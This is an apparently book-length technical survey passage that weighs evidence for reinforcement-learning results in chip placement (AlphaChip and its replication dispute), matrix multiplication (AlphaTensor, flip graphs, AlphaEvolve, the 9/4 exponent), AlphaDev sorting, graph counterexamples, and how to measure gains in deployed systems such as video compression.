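AlphaChip's training is not fully repeatable. Cheng and colleagues found that with the same seed, design and machine, one run could converge and another fail. They therefore trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on Ariane at 7 nanometres, three times with each of three seeds, and ran annealing with ten seeds. The figures below are means, with the standard deviation of individual runs after the ± sign.

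| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (metres) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 0.949 ± 0.010 | 1.008 ± 0.015 | −160 ± 88 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.926 ± 0.010 | 0.898 ± 0.005 | −94 ± 33 |

Annealing's advantages in proxy cost and wire length are far too large to attribute to chance. The timing difference is less certain, at about two standard errors. In three AlphaChip runs with the same seed, total negative slack, a timing measure, ranged from −164 to −355 nanoseconds.

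The main comparison used only one annealing seed per case, so its count of timing wins is unreliable. On this same design, the pre-trained AlphaChip beat annealing, with −105 against −141. But −141 was the worst of annealing's ten results, and their average of −94 would have beaten AlphaChip. AlphaChip's −105 is also uncertain, because the seed study didn't repeat the pre-trained version. That study's evidence against AlphaChip is strongest for training from scratch on one design.

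### The objections from AlphaChip's developers

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, three of the original paper's authors, argued in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the 2023 study had not tested AlphaChip fairly. The updated study addresses their objections, some more fully than others.

They objected that the 2023 study had omitted pre-training. At the time, Google had not released the pre-training scripts and had stated in its documentation that training from scratch gave comparable or better results on Ariane. Cheng and colleagues have since tested both Google's pre-trained network and networks they had pre-trained themselves. On Ariane, pre-training didn't noticeably shorten the time to reach a good layout, although an earlier Google paper had reported that training from scratch took five times as long.

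The results on the larger designs support the developers' objection more than Cheng and colleagues' summary suggests. In the five BlackParrot and MemPool Group cases where both versions finished training, starting from Google's pre-trained network gave a proxy cost 8% to 15% lower than training from scratch. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, it also shortened the routed wire by 31%. Pre-training, which the 2023 study left out, therefore matters. Even with it, however, AlphaChip had a higher proxy cost than annealing on all three versions of BlackParrot.

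The researchers had less success with their own pre-training. They made variants of MemPool Group by flipping the design or shifting its external connections. Training on three or four variants converged, but training on five or seven did not within the 50 iterations they allowed. They left open whether more computation would have helped.

Another objection was that the 2023 study used too little computing power. It ran 26 processes to collect training experience, while the updated study ran 256 and the original work ran 512. The original work also used 16 graphics processors, where Cheng and colleagues used eight. According to a Google paper they cite, extra collection processes speed up training without improving the result, and eight graphics processors are enough if each training batch is large enough. Cheng and colleagues used the batch size that paper recommends. Their most convincing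 check showed that they ran AlphaChip properly on at least one design, Ariane, which Google itself published. AlphaChip's proxy cost there was 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with pre-training, both lower than the 0.787 of Google's best published run.

The developers also said that some of the 2023 training runs had not converged. The updated study doubled the number of iterations and restarted failed runs before counting them as failures, but some still failed. This seems to answer the objection adequately for anyone considering the released software, since an ordinary user would face the same failures. Google's engineers may still know settings that would prevent them.

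They objected that the 45- and 12-nanometre test designs were old, because Google's chips use newer technologies. The 7-nanometre cases gave similar overall results. Cheng and colleagues also converted Google's public 7-nanometre Ariane design into a standard format and made copies two and four times as large. These files lack the information needed for full routing, so the comparison had to use estimated wire length and proxy cost.

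| Design | Macros | AlphaChip: proxy cost, hours | Annealing: proxy cost, hours | Annealing's saving in estimated wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Ariane | 133 | 0.761, 55 | 0.750, 11 | 14% |
| Twice the size | 266 | 0.735, 86 | 0.729, 7 | 14% |
| Four times the size | 532 | 0.707, 189 | 0.693, 10 | 12% |

AlphaChip here means the version with Google's pre-training. Training from scratch failed on the largest design, another sign that pre-training is useful. AlphaChip also scaled slightly better than annealing. Its wire length on the largest design was 3.7% more than four times its wire length on the original, while annealing's was 6.4% more than four times.

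Cheng and colleagues list the remaining gap for each objection as "None", which is too strong for pre-training. Google's 20 training blocks and its test blocks are private, and a network trained on TPU blocks may do better on another TPU block than on a public processor. Only Google, or someone with access to its designs, can test that. Markov notes that outsiders also can't rule out that the private training data included public test circuits, which would make AlphaChip look better than it is on new designs.

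The updated study doesn't cover every current version of AlphaChip either. Google's code can now use DREAMPlace, a separate placement program, to position the clusters. Cheng and colleagues left this version out of the main comparison because they aimed to test the 2021 method. Cheng and Kahng also have a stake in one of the rival methods, RePlAce, which they helped develop. But the team published its code, data and layouts, and other researchers have independently reproduced the annealing results. As of November 2025, the team knew of no published reproduction of the original claims by anyone outside Google.

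### Use in production

In September 2024, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, wrote that AlphaChip's "superhuman chip layouts are used in hardware around the world". The developers also said that AlphaChip had placed production blocks with more than 500 macros. The magazine Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results for its article *Updates Spark Uproar*, but they did not provide any.

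Production use is evidence that AlphaChip can produce layouts good enough to manufacture, because engineers wouldn't knowingly send a block with serious timing faults to a factory. Production use also suggests that the tool fits into Google's working process, which no public benchmark tests.

A layout can be good enough to use without being better than the alternatives. If designers try several placers on each block and keep the best layout, a method that loses on most blocks can still contribute to many chips. Engineers may also correct a layout before using it. To support the claim that AlphaChip is "superhuman", Google would need to publish routed results from AlphaChip, annealing, a current commercial placer and human designers on the same blocks, including those where AlphaChip lost. It could do this without revealing the circuits, but outsiders would then have to trust its measurements.

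### The publication record

*Nature* published the original paper in 2021 with a commentary by Kahng, who withdrew the commentary after attempts to replicate the results. In September 2023, the journal added a note to the paper saying that its performance claims had been questioned and that the editors were investigating. A year later, it removed the note and published an addendum that clarified the methods and added results for another private block. *Nature* has not retracted the paper.

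In a critique published in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024, Markov argues that errors in conduct, analysis and reporting substantially undermine the paper's integrity. The ACM has attached a notice of concern to the critique. A former Google employee has alleged fraud in a lawsuit, and the paper's authors deny the allegations.

None of these editorial decisions settles how well AlphaChip works. The end of *Nature*'s inquiry didn't make the private data available, and the notice on Markov's article doesn't affect the measurements from San Diego, which readers can examine separately.

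### Newer placers and the 2026 contest

Researchers have since changed almost every part of AlphaChip's design. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists several reinforcement-learning successors. ChiPFormer learns from stored layouts, EfficientPlace adds Monte Carlo tree search, and MaskRegulate improves an existing layout instead of building one from scratch. The paper's own method uses evolutionary search to vary and select complete layouts, then further tunes the most critical macros.

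*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) keeps reinforcement learning but learns the reward from expert layouts, because the proxy cost leaves out things a good placement depends on, such as power delivery and the space around each macro. This gives up part of the original aim, since the program now needs good human layouts to learn from, and the learned reward still has to be checked against routed chips. Cheng and colleagues complain that results for the reinforcement-learning placers they surveyed cover only old contest designs and omit measurements after full routing.

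A public contest in 2026 offered an open comparison of methods. Partcl and Hudson River Trading's *macro place challenge 2026* accepted any open-source method, including reinforcement learning, with a limit of one hour per design. The first stage ranked entries by average proxy cost on 17 IBM designs from 2004. The organisers' leaderboard after the May deadline included these results:

| Entry | Average proxy cost |
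|---|---|
| Klein-4 | 0.985 |
| tobias-x | 0.988 |
| Vibe | 0.994 |
| RePlAce (baseline) | 1.458 |
| Simulated annealing (baseline) | 2.125 |

It is unclear who won. Naveen Venkat reports in *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)* that the Archgen team's first place was verified, with a score of 0.951. But the leaderboard above lists Archgen as disqualified because two macros overlapped in one design. These accounts may date from different stages of judging.

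The methods are easier to establish than the final ranking. Notes on an earlier leaderboard from Partcl and Hudson River Trading describe several leading entries. Two started from the analytical placers DREAMPlace or Xplace, which move many components together to reduce a smooth cost function, and then improved the result with local search. Another combined several kinds of local search with simulated annealing. None of the notes on the leading entries mentions reinforcement learning.

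Archgen also used analytical placement and local search. Venkat describes generating several starting layouts, selecting the most promising and testing small moves with a fast version of the official score. In the team's logged GPU runs, the program tested 11.7 million moves and accepted about 2% of them. Almost all the effort went into repeated improvement, which AlphaChip's one-pass construction doesn't allow.

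The contest is good evidence that classical methods can lower this proxy cost quickly. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because there is no sign that a strong pre-trained placer took part. The time limit ruled out AlphaChip's usual training during the test, though teams could train on the public designs beforehand.

The age of the designs also limits the conclusions. The RePlAce baseline beat annealing on all 17 IBM designs, whereas annealing had the lower proxy cost in all nine of Cheng and colleagues' newer cases. The first-stage score also has the imbalance seen on BlackParrot. In one late version of Archgen's program, wire length contributed only 8% of the total cost, while congestion contributed 65%.

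The organisers planned a second stage to address this problem. The seven best entries would go through full routing on newer designs, including one or two the teams had not seen. The $20,000 grand prize depended on timing and area at this stage. To win it, an entry had to beat both baselines, however low its proxy cost was.

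## Algorithms found by reinforcement learning: new, correct and useful

A newly discovered algorithm is much easier to check than the claims for AlphaChip. Testing those claims required designs that outsiders didn't have and measurements that varied from run to run. An algorithm is a list of instructions, so anyone who has it can work out whether it always gives the right answer, regardless of which program found it.

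A correct algorithm may not be new, or may be new only under conditions that a headline leaves out. It may also be new but useless, because existing programs run faster on real computers. A calculation can establish that an algorithm is correct, but judging whether it is new requires checking what others have published, and judging whether it is useful requires measurements.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

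A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Number the entries of two 2 × 2 matrices row by row, as a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>4</sub> and b<sub>1</sub> to b<sub>4</sub>. The first entry of their product is

c<sub>1</sub> = a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>b<sub>3</sub>,

and the other three have the same form, so the school method needs eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by multiplying sums of entries and then adding and subtracting the results. One of Strassen's products is (a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>4</sub>)(b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>4</sub>), which contributes to both c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>4</sub>.

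DeepMind's AlphaTensor searches for such shortcuts. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes the task with a three-dimensional array, or tensor. For 2 × 2 matrices, the array has 4 × 4 × 4 entries. The entry at position (i, j, k) is 1 if the product a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub> is a term in c<sub>k</sub>, and 0 otherwise, so the array contains eight ones.

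A single multiplication combines the a's with weights u, combines the b's with weights v, and adds the result to the c's with weights w. Its own array has the entry u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub>w<sub>k</sub> at position (i, j, k). An algorithm with R multiplications is therefore a set of R such simple arrays that add up to the full one:

T<sub>ijk</sub> = Σ<sub>r</sub> u<sub>i</sub><sup>(r)</sup> v<sub>j</sub><sup>(r)</sup> w<sub>k</sub><sup>(r)</sup>, with r running from 1 to R.

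The smallest possible R is the rank of the array, and finding it for three-dimensional arrays is NP-hard in general. Checking a proposed answer is easy, since a program only has to add up the simple arrays and compare the sum with the original array, entry by entry. For 5 × 5 matrices, the array has 25³ = 15,625 entries.

### AlphaTensor's game and training

In AlphaTensor's one-player game, the state is what remains of the array after the moves so far. On each move, the player chooses u, v and w, subtracts the corresponding simple array from the state and loses one point. The game ends when only zeros remain. If the player runs out of moves first, it loses further points based on an upper bound on the rank of what is left. The school method for 2 × 2 matrices scores −8 and Strassen's scores −7.

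A move that is part of a good algorithm can initially increase the number of non-zero entries left to clear. Strassen's product (a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>4</sub>)(b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>4</sub>), added to c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>4</sub>, has an array with eight ones, only two of which match ones in the target array. Subtracting it from the target clears those two entries but creates six new ones, so the number of non-zero entries rises from eight to 12. A greedy player that tried to clear as many entries as possible with each move would never choose this one.

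The number of possible moves is also far larger than in chess. For 4 × 4 matrices, a move sets 48 weights, each with five allowed values, which gives 5<sup>48</sup> combinations, or about 3.6 × 10<sup>33</sup>. AlphaTensor can't list them all, so its policy proposes a small sample and the tree search compares only those. One success is enough to set a record, so the search values a state by the better part of its predicted range of results instead of the average.

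AlphaTensor learned partly by reinforcement learning and partly by imitation. Splitting an array into simple arrays is hard, but adding up randomly chosen simple arrays easily produces one with a known solution. Fawzi and colleagues made five million such examples and trained the network to recover the simple arrays. The network also learned from its own games on the real target. Combining the two kinds of training worked much better than either alone, even though the random arrays have different properties from those of matrix multiplication.

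AlphaTensor's designers also had it play the same problem in about 100,000 different bases. Changing the basis replaces the entries of the matrices with combinations of them, which changes the array but not its rank. A solution in any basis converts back into an algorithm for the original problem. The changes of basis make the games more varied and can lead to algorithms that need weights other than the five allowed ones when written in the original basis. AlphaTensor started without known multiplication algorithms, but its designers supplied considerable knowledge about the problem's symmetries.

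A training run took a week on 64 cores of Google's AI chips, with another 1,600 processes playing games. The published results come from several such runs. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023), which applies constraint programming to the same problem, points out that Fawzi and colleagues don't estimate the total computation needed to find their algorithms. *OpenTensor* (2024), by Sun and Li at Fudan University, reports reproducing the method and finding efficient algorithms with it.

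### What the records mean

AlphaTensor covered 20 combinations of matrix sizes up to 5 × 5. In ordinary arithmetic, it improved on the best published number of multiplications for three of them and matched it for the rest. For example, it reduced the number from 80 to 76 for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 one. Fawzi and colleagues also combined its algorithms to improve the records for more than 70 larger sizes.

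The best-known result is AlphaTensor's algorithm for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2, an arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, in which 1 + 1 = 0. The algorithm uses 47 multiplications, while applying Strassen's method twice takes 7² = 49. AlphaTensor didn't find an algorithm that uses fewer than 49 in ordinary arithmetic.

Small savings grow with matrix size because these algorithms also work on blocks. A large matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are smaller matrices, and the same method can then be used to multiply those blocks. For N × N matrices with N = 2<sup>k</sup>, Strassen's method takes 7<sup>k</sup> = N<sup>log₂ 7</sup> multiplications, so its exponent is about 2.807. For AlphaTensor's method the exponent is log<sub>4</sub> 47, about 2.777. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes 64<sup>5</sup> ≈ 1,074 million multiplications by the school method,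 49<sup>5</sup> ≈ 282 million by Strassen's and 47<sup>5</sup> ≈ 229 million by AlphaTensor's.

AlphaTensor found the first improvement on Strassen's two-step method for 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2. The new method's exponent of 2.777 was not a record, since theorists had already proved that exponents below 2.373 are possible, though with methods too cumbersome for any matrix used in practice.

One of AlphaTensor's results applies to matrices of every size. The task was to multiply a list of n numbers by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which the entries on one side of the diagonal are the negatives of those on the other. Fawzi and colleagues noticed a pattern in the program's solutions for small n, extended it to every n and proved that it works. The resulting method takes (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half as many as earlier methods for large n.

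### Fewer multiplications and faster programs

Strassen's method uses one fewer multiplication than the school method, but 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. For 2 × 2 matrices of plain numbers, that makes 25 operations instead of 12. If the entries are blocks of size b, the saved multiplication would have taken 2b³ − b² operations and the 14 extra additions and subtractions take 14b², so Strassen's method uses fewer operations from b = 8. In practice the blocks must be much larger for the method to be faster, because additions require moving a lot of data and processors have circuits and software tuned for ordinary matrix multiplication.

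Fawzi and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which a correct algorithm also lost points for its measured running time. The algorithms split each matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and used the standard software to multiply the blocks. The table shows the percentage speed-ups over standard multiplication on two chips from 2017. AlphaTensor optimised its algorithms only for the smallest size shown.

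| Matrix size | Nvidia V100: Strassen twice | V100: AlphaTensor | Google TPU v2: Strassen twice | TPU v2: AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 10.3 |
| 14,336 | 16.1 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 13.4 |
| 20,480 | 21.3 | 23.9 | 8.4 | 13.9 |

DeepMind's announcement, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), describes the algorithms as 10–20% faster than commonly used ones. That is a fair comparison with standard software, but Strassen's 1969 method already offered much of the gain. AlphaTensor added a further 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points on the Nvidia chip and 3.4 to 5.5 on Google's.

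The faster algorithms used no fewer multiplications than Strassen's and more additions, but in an arrangement the compiler could group into efficient steps. The speed-ups fell to 2.8% and 4.4% when each algorithm ran on the chip it was not designed for. Rewarding speed thus produced useful algorithms, but each was specific to one chip and its software. Fawzi and colleagues left numerical stability (how far rounding errors grow) for later work, so a user would have to check it before adopting such an algorithm.

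### A cheap classical rival

Within the month, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), two mathematicians at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, improved one of the records with a method that multiplies 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 in 95 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaTensor's. Their paper is titled *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z<sub>2</sub><sup>5×5</sup> is still not the end of the story*, after the initials of AlphaTensor's 13 authors. They also found a different 47-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices by starting from the school method, which uses 64 multiplications.

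They explained their technique in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022). It uses no learning and always keeps a correct algorithm. Suppose an algorithm computes the product A·B and adds it to some entries of the result, Γ, and also computes A·B′ and adds it to Γ′. The two products share the factor A. A flip replaces them with

- A·(B + B′), added to Γ;
- A·B′, added to Γ′ − Γ.

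The subtraction in the second line cancels the extra A·B′ in the first, so the flip changes neither the result nor the number of multiplications. After many random flips, though, two products may have both factors in common. The program can then compute that product once instead of twice.

A simple program can make 100 million flips in minutes with almost no memory. For 3 × 3 matrices, more than 95% of random walks went from 27 multiplications to 23 within 10 million steps, matching the number Julian Laderman found by hand in 1976. For larger matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer kept pools of 20,000 algorithms at each level and started new walks from those.

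| Matrices | Arithmetic | Best before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Flip graphs, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | ordinary | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | ordinary | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | ordinary | 98 | 98 | 97 |

AlphaTensor did contribute to the algorithm with 95 multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2. The random walks got stuck at 97 multiplications when they started from the school method, but reached 95 within seconds when they started from AlphaTensor's algorithm, which uses 96. Two years later, Arai and colleagues reached 94 without using AlphaTensor's algorithm. They started with 2 × 2 matrices and extended the best algorithms one row or column at a time.

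AlphaTensor's results were new at the time and revived interest in the problem. But the flip-graph results show that most of them could have been found without a neural network. The right test in 2022 would have been a comparison with a strong random search, but no one had yet thought of flip-graph search.

Kauers and Moosbauer also tested how far the results modulo 2 carry over to ordinary numbers. A standard procedure tries to extend an algorithm from arithmetic modulo 2 to modulo 4, then 8 and so on, until its coefficients can be read off as ordinary fractions or whole numbers. With this procedure, none of their more than 100,000 algorithms with 47 multiplications could be extended even to modulo 4. The claim that 4 × 4 matrices can be multiplied with 47 multiplications is therefore correct only for arithmetic modulo 2.

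### Later records

In May 2025 DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to search for programs. One of its results was a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which gives an exponent of log<sub>4</sub> 48, about 2.792. Shmuel Winograd's 1968 method also needs only 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary or complex numbers, but it relies on xy being equal to yx. That isn't true when x and y are matrix blocks, so Winograd's method can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, whereas AlphaEvolve's can.

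*Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Wood, 2025) reports that Dumas and colleagues soon removed the complex numbers from the 48-multiplication method, although it still needs the fraction ½. Kauers and Wood improved the records for about thirty matrix sizes. They let the random walk move between sizes by adding or deleting a row or column, or by joining algorithms for two smaller problems. Some of their searches started from AlphaEvolve's algorithms and others from scratch.

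Searches sometimes ended with fewer multiplications when they started with more. For multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 6 matrix, walks that began with 58 multiplications stopped at 56, while walks that began with 60 reached 54. Kauers and Wood say that luck, computing power and search settings all affect the outcome, but the starting point matters more. Programs that learn can therefore help classical search by supplying unusual starting points, even when they don't hold the final record.

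### The exponent is 9/4

None of these searches could have determined how fast matrix multiplication can be in principle. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power such that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω operations, up to an arbitrarily small margin in the exponent. It can't be below 2, because the result has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. By 2024, decades of work had lowered the upper bound to about 2.371.

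On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the two parts of the result. In October, OpenAI had shown that methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist for complex numbers. In November, it extended this to every number system and proved that no method can have a lower exponent. It argued that such a method would make it possible to compress certain networks for comparing lists of words beyond a limit that OpenAI had established separately. OpenAI also formalised the value of the exponent in the proof assistant Lean.

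The October proof showed that the fast methods exist without constructing them. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then gave an explicit construction. It obtains c + 2 products of polynomials, one of them only in part, from c multiplications of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating this in many variables yields a method like Strassen's for blocks, with any exponent above

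(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 2 this is 3, no better than the school method. For c = 10 it is 2.367, below the old record, and it approaches 2.25 as c grows.

The theorem changes nothing for practical computing, because the exponent describes growth for ever larger matrices and ignores constant factors, which Pass calls "enormous" for the new method. It also doesn't settle how few multiplications small matrices need. A 4 × 4 method that works on blocks can't have an exponent below 9/4, so it needs at least 23 multiplications (4<sup>9/4</sup> ≈ 22.6). The best known methods use 47 or 48.

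Faisal reports in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (2026) that OpenAI credited the October proof to an unnamed internal model. Such models usually receive some reinforcement learning, but this one did not use AlphaTensor's approach. It produced a mathematical argument about matrices of all sizes, whereas AlphaTensor played a game with one array at a time. No number of such games could have shown that 9/4 is a lower limit.

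### AlphaDev and the sorting of short lists

In 2023, DeepMind applied AlphaDev, a version of AlphaZero, to sorting, where the programs in use were already very good. AlphaDev writes in assembly language, whose instructions correspond closely to a processor's individual operations, such as copying a number, comparing two numbers, or copying a number only if the last comparison had a certain result. The state is the program so far and the contents of the processor's memory after running it on test lists. Each move adds one instruction, and the reward combines correctness on the test lists with speed. AlphaDev estimated speed by counting instructions for routines that sort lists of a fixed length, and used measured running time for routines that accept several lengths.

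AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the human version, and another that sorts five numbers in 42 instructions instead of 46. One saving comes from calculating only the smaller of A and B where the usual program calculates the smallest of A, B and C. The answer must be the same because earlier steps ensure that B is no larger than C.

Such a program can be checked completely if it only compares and copies numbers, because the result then depends only on their relative order. Three numbers can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties, and five numbers in 541. A program that correctly sorts every case for a given length will correctly sort any list of that length.

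DeepMind reported that the new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for very short lists but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. Long lists gain less because the program repeatedly splits them and calls the short routines only at the end. If "70% faster" means 1.7 times the speed, the short routines would have had to take about 4% of the original sorting time to give a total saving of 1.7%.

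Engineers added the routines to libc++, a widely used C++ standard library, which shows that its maintainers considered the code correct and worth having. But the new code also avoids conditional jumps, which slow a processor down when it predicts them wrongly. Programmers already knew that technique, so the 70% doesn't measure what AlphaDev's search contributed.

A later test shows how much it matters what AlphaDev's routines are compared with. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports that merge sort, a classical method, became 2.4 times as fast on lists of 25,000 items when it used AlphaDev's routines for short pieces. But the lists were already in order, and classical programs have long used simple hand-written routines for short pieces. The result therefore supports using a special routine for short pieces more than it supports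 using AlphaDev's in particular.

*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) instead compared AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers with a straightforward C++ program. Each sorted 32,768 lists drawn at random from the 13 possible orders. Excluding the time spent reading the test cases, AlphaDev's program took 6% longer. This was a single run on one set-up, and such a small difference might reverse on another processor. The result still shows that the shortest program found by a computationally intensive search need not be faster than one that a good programmer writes and a compiler optimises.

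Exhaustive methods also work well here because the programs are so short. In 2025, Marcel Ullrich and Sebastian Hack generated sorting routines by systematically searching the possible programs and discarding those that could not lead to a correct one. Such a search needs no training and, unlike reinforcement learning, can prove that a routine has the fewest possible instructions if it covers every shorter program.

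### Wagner's counterexamples

Mathematicians can use the same approach to disprove conjectures. A claim about all graphs is false if a single graph violates it, and checking that graph is usually quick. In *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks* (2021), Adam Wagner used the cross-entropy method, a simple form of reinforcement learning, to look for such graphs.

One of the conjectures concerned two properties of a connected graph with n nodes. The matching number μ is the largest number of lines that can be chosen so that no two meet at a node. The other property, λ, is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which nodes are joined, and it tends to be large when some nodes have many neighbours. The conjecture was that

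λ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1.

Wagner's program goes through all the possible lines between nodes in a fixed order, and a neural network gives the probability of including each one. A graph with 19 nodes requires 171 decisions. The program builds many graphs, scores each by how close it comes to violating the conjecture, and trains the network to imitate the decisions behind the best ones. It then uses the adjusted network to build new graphs. The method uses no value network or tree search, and it resembles an evolutionary algorithm because it selects the best graphs of each generation. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) describes how the network soon learned to favour tree-like graphs and eventually reached a counterexample with 19 nodes.

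A reader can check a counterexample of that size by hand. One such graph has two hubs, each joined to eight end nodes of its own and to a shared middle node. Every line touches a hub, so μ = 2. A short calculation gives λ² = 8 + 2 = 10, so λ + μ is about 5.16, which is below the conjectured minimum of √18 + 1, or about 5.24.

The same method disproved several other conjectures. Wagner called it an ideal baseline to try first and suggested that more sophisticated reinforcement learning might do much better on some problems. But simpler search also worked well. In 2022, Milo Roucairol and Tristan Cazenave refuted conjectures of this kind within minutes using Monte Carlo search without a neural network. In 2023, Abbas Mehrabian and colleagues compared AlphaZero with tabu search at fitting as many lines as possible into a graph without creating loops of three or four nodes. Both methods improved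 on known results for several sizes when they started the search for larger graphs from good smaller ones. Arai and colleagues used a similar approach with matrices.

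## Measuring gains in systems that are in use

A graph that disproves a conjecture needs checking only once, but a program that controls a cooling plant makes new decisions every few minutes, in weather that never repeats exactly. Engineers can measure how much electricity the plant used on a given afternoon, but they can only estimate how much it would have used under the old controller. Any figure for the saving includes that estimate, so its reliability depends on how the engineers compared the two controllers.

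### Three ways to compare methods in operation

Where possible, a company randomly assigns users or requests to the old or the new method. The two groups then differ only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure, and a large sample keeps those differences small. The trial shows what the new method did for those users during that period, but not whether the gain will last. It works only if the treatment of one user doesn't affect the others.

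Ride-hailing does not meet this condition, because all the riders in a city share the same drivers. In an invented example, a city has 120 requests and enough drivers for 100. Half the requests go to a new matching method that claims nearby drivers faster. It serves 55 of its 60 requests and leaves drivers for only 45 of the other 60. The new method looks 22% better, although the city would have had 100 rides with either method alone. The comparison can also hide part of a real gain. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) point out that a method that spreads drivers better across a city also helps the riders in the comparison group.

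The usual remedy is a switchback experiment, which alternates the whole system between the two methods. Everyone gets the same method at any time, so neither group can take drivers from the other. This design introduces a risk of carryover, because each period begins with the drivers where the previous method sent them. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces the first formal discussion of this risk to a 1939 paper by Cochran.

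Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculate how carryover affects the error of switchback estimates. In their model, the error of an ordinary estimate shrinks in proportion to T<sup>−1/3</sup>, where T is the length of the experiment, compared with T<sup>−1/2</sup> if there were no carryover. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as long instead of four. Discarding the data from a well-chosen period after each switch brings the rate close to T<sup>−1/2</sup> again.

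Precision depends on the number of switching periods, as *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains, so having many users doesn't guarantee a precise result. A city may have a million rides in a month but only 30 periods if the company switches once a day. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback* (2024) warns that the design may be unsuitable where carryover is large, switching is expensive or the system changes rapidly. The design also misses slow effects, such as drivers leaving the company after a bad month.

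The simplest design compares performance before and after a system's introduction. Weather, demand and equipment may have changed in the meantime. Companies are also more likely to replace a system after a bad spell, which might have ended anyway. Adjusting for temperature or demand helps, but analysts can't adjust for changes that nobody recorded. The comparison can show that energy use fell, but it is weak evidence that the new system caused the fall.

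### From a local gain to the total

A large improvement to a small part of an operation improves the whole only slightly. If cooling takes 10% of a site's power, cutting cooling power by 40% saves 4% of the total. Similarly, as with the kernels discussed earlier, if a routine takes 2% of a program's running time, doubling its speed saves 1%, and making it 100 times as fast saves only 1.98%. The overall saving is smaller still if only part of the company uses the new method. These figures are illustrative.

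| Local gain | Share of the total | Where the method runs | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% less energy for cooling | 10% of a site's power | The whole site | 4% of the site's power |
| 40% less energy for cooling | 10% of each site's power | One of five equal sites | 0.8% of the company's power |
| A routine runs twice as fast | 2% of running time | Every run | 1% of running time |
| 4% less data per video | All video data | A quarter of the traffic | 1% of video data |

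A saving of 1% can be worth millions to a large company, but it is hard to detect. Suppose a plant's daily energy use varies independently from day to day, with a standard deviation of 10%. If each of two controllers runs for 45 days, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 10% × √(2/45), or about 2.1%. A trial of this length would easily detect a saving of 9%, but it could not reliably distinguish a saving of 1% from random variation.

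### Video compression at YouTube

MuZero's first practical use was in a codec, a program that compresses video for storage and streaming. For each frame, the codec's rate control chooses a number from 0 to 255 that sets how strongly to compress it. Data used for a still scene at the start is not available for a car chase at the end, so each choice affects the later ones.

Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, trained MuZero by reinforcement learning to make these choices. Each attempt counted as a win or a loss against the program's own running average for the same video and size limit. Keeping to the limit took priority over improving the picture. Unlike Ranked Reward's single threshold, a separate average for each video allows for differences in difficulty, but the program must encode every training video several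 times. Training used tree search with 200 simulations per decision. The finished controller doesn't search, because encoding has to be fast, and instead takes the policy's most probable choice.

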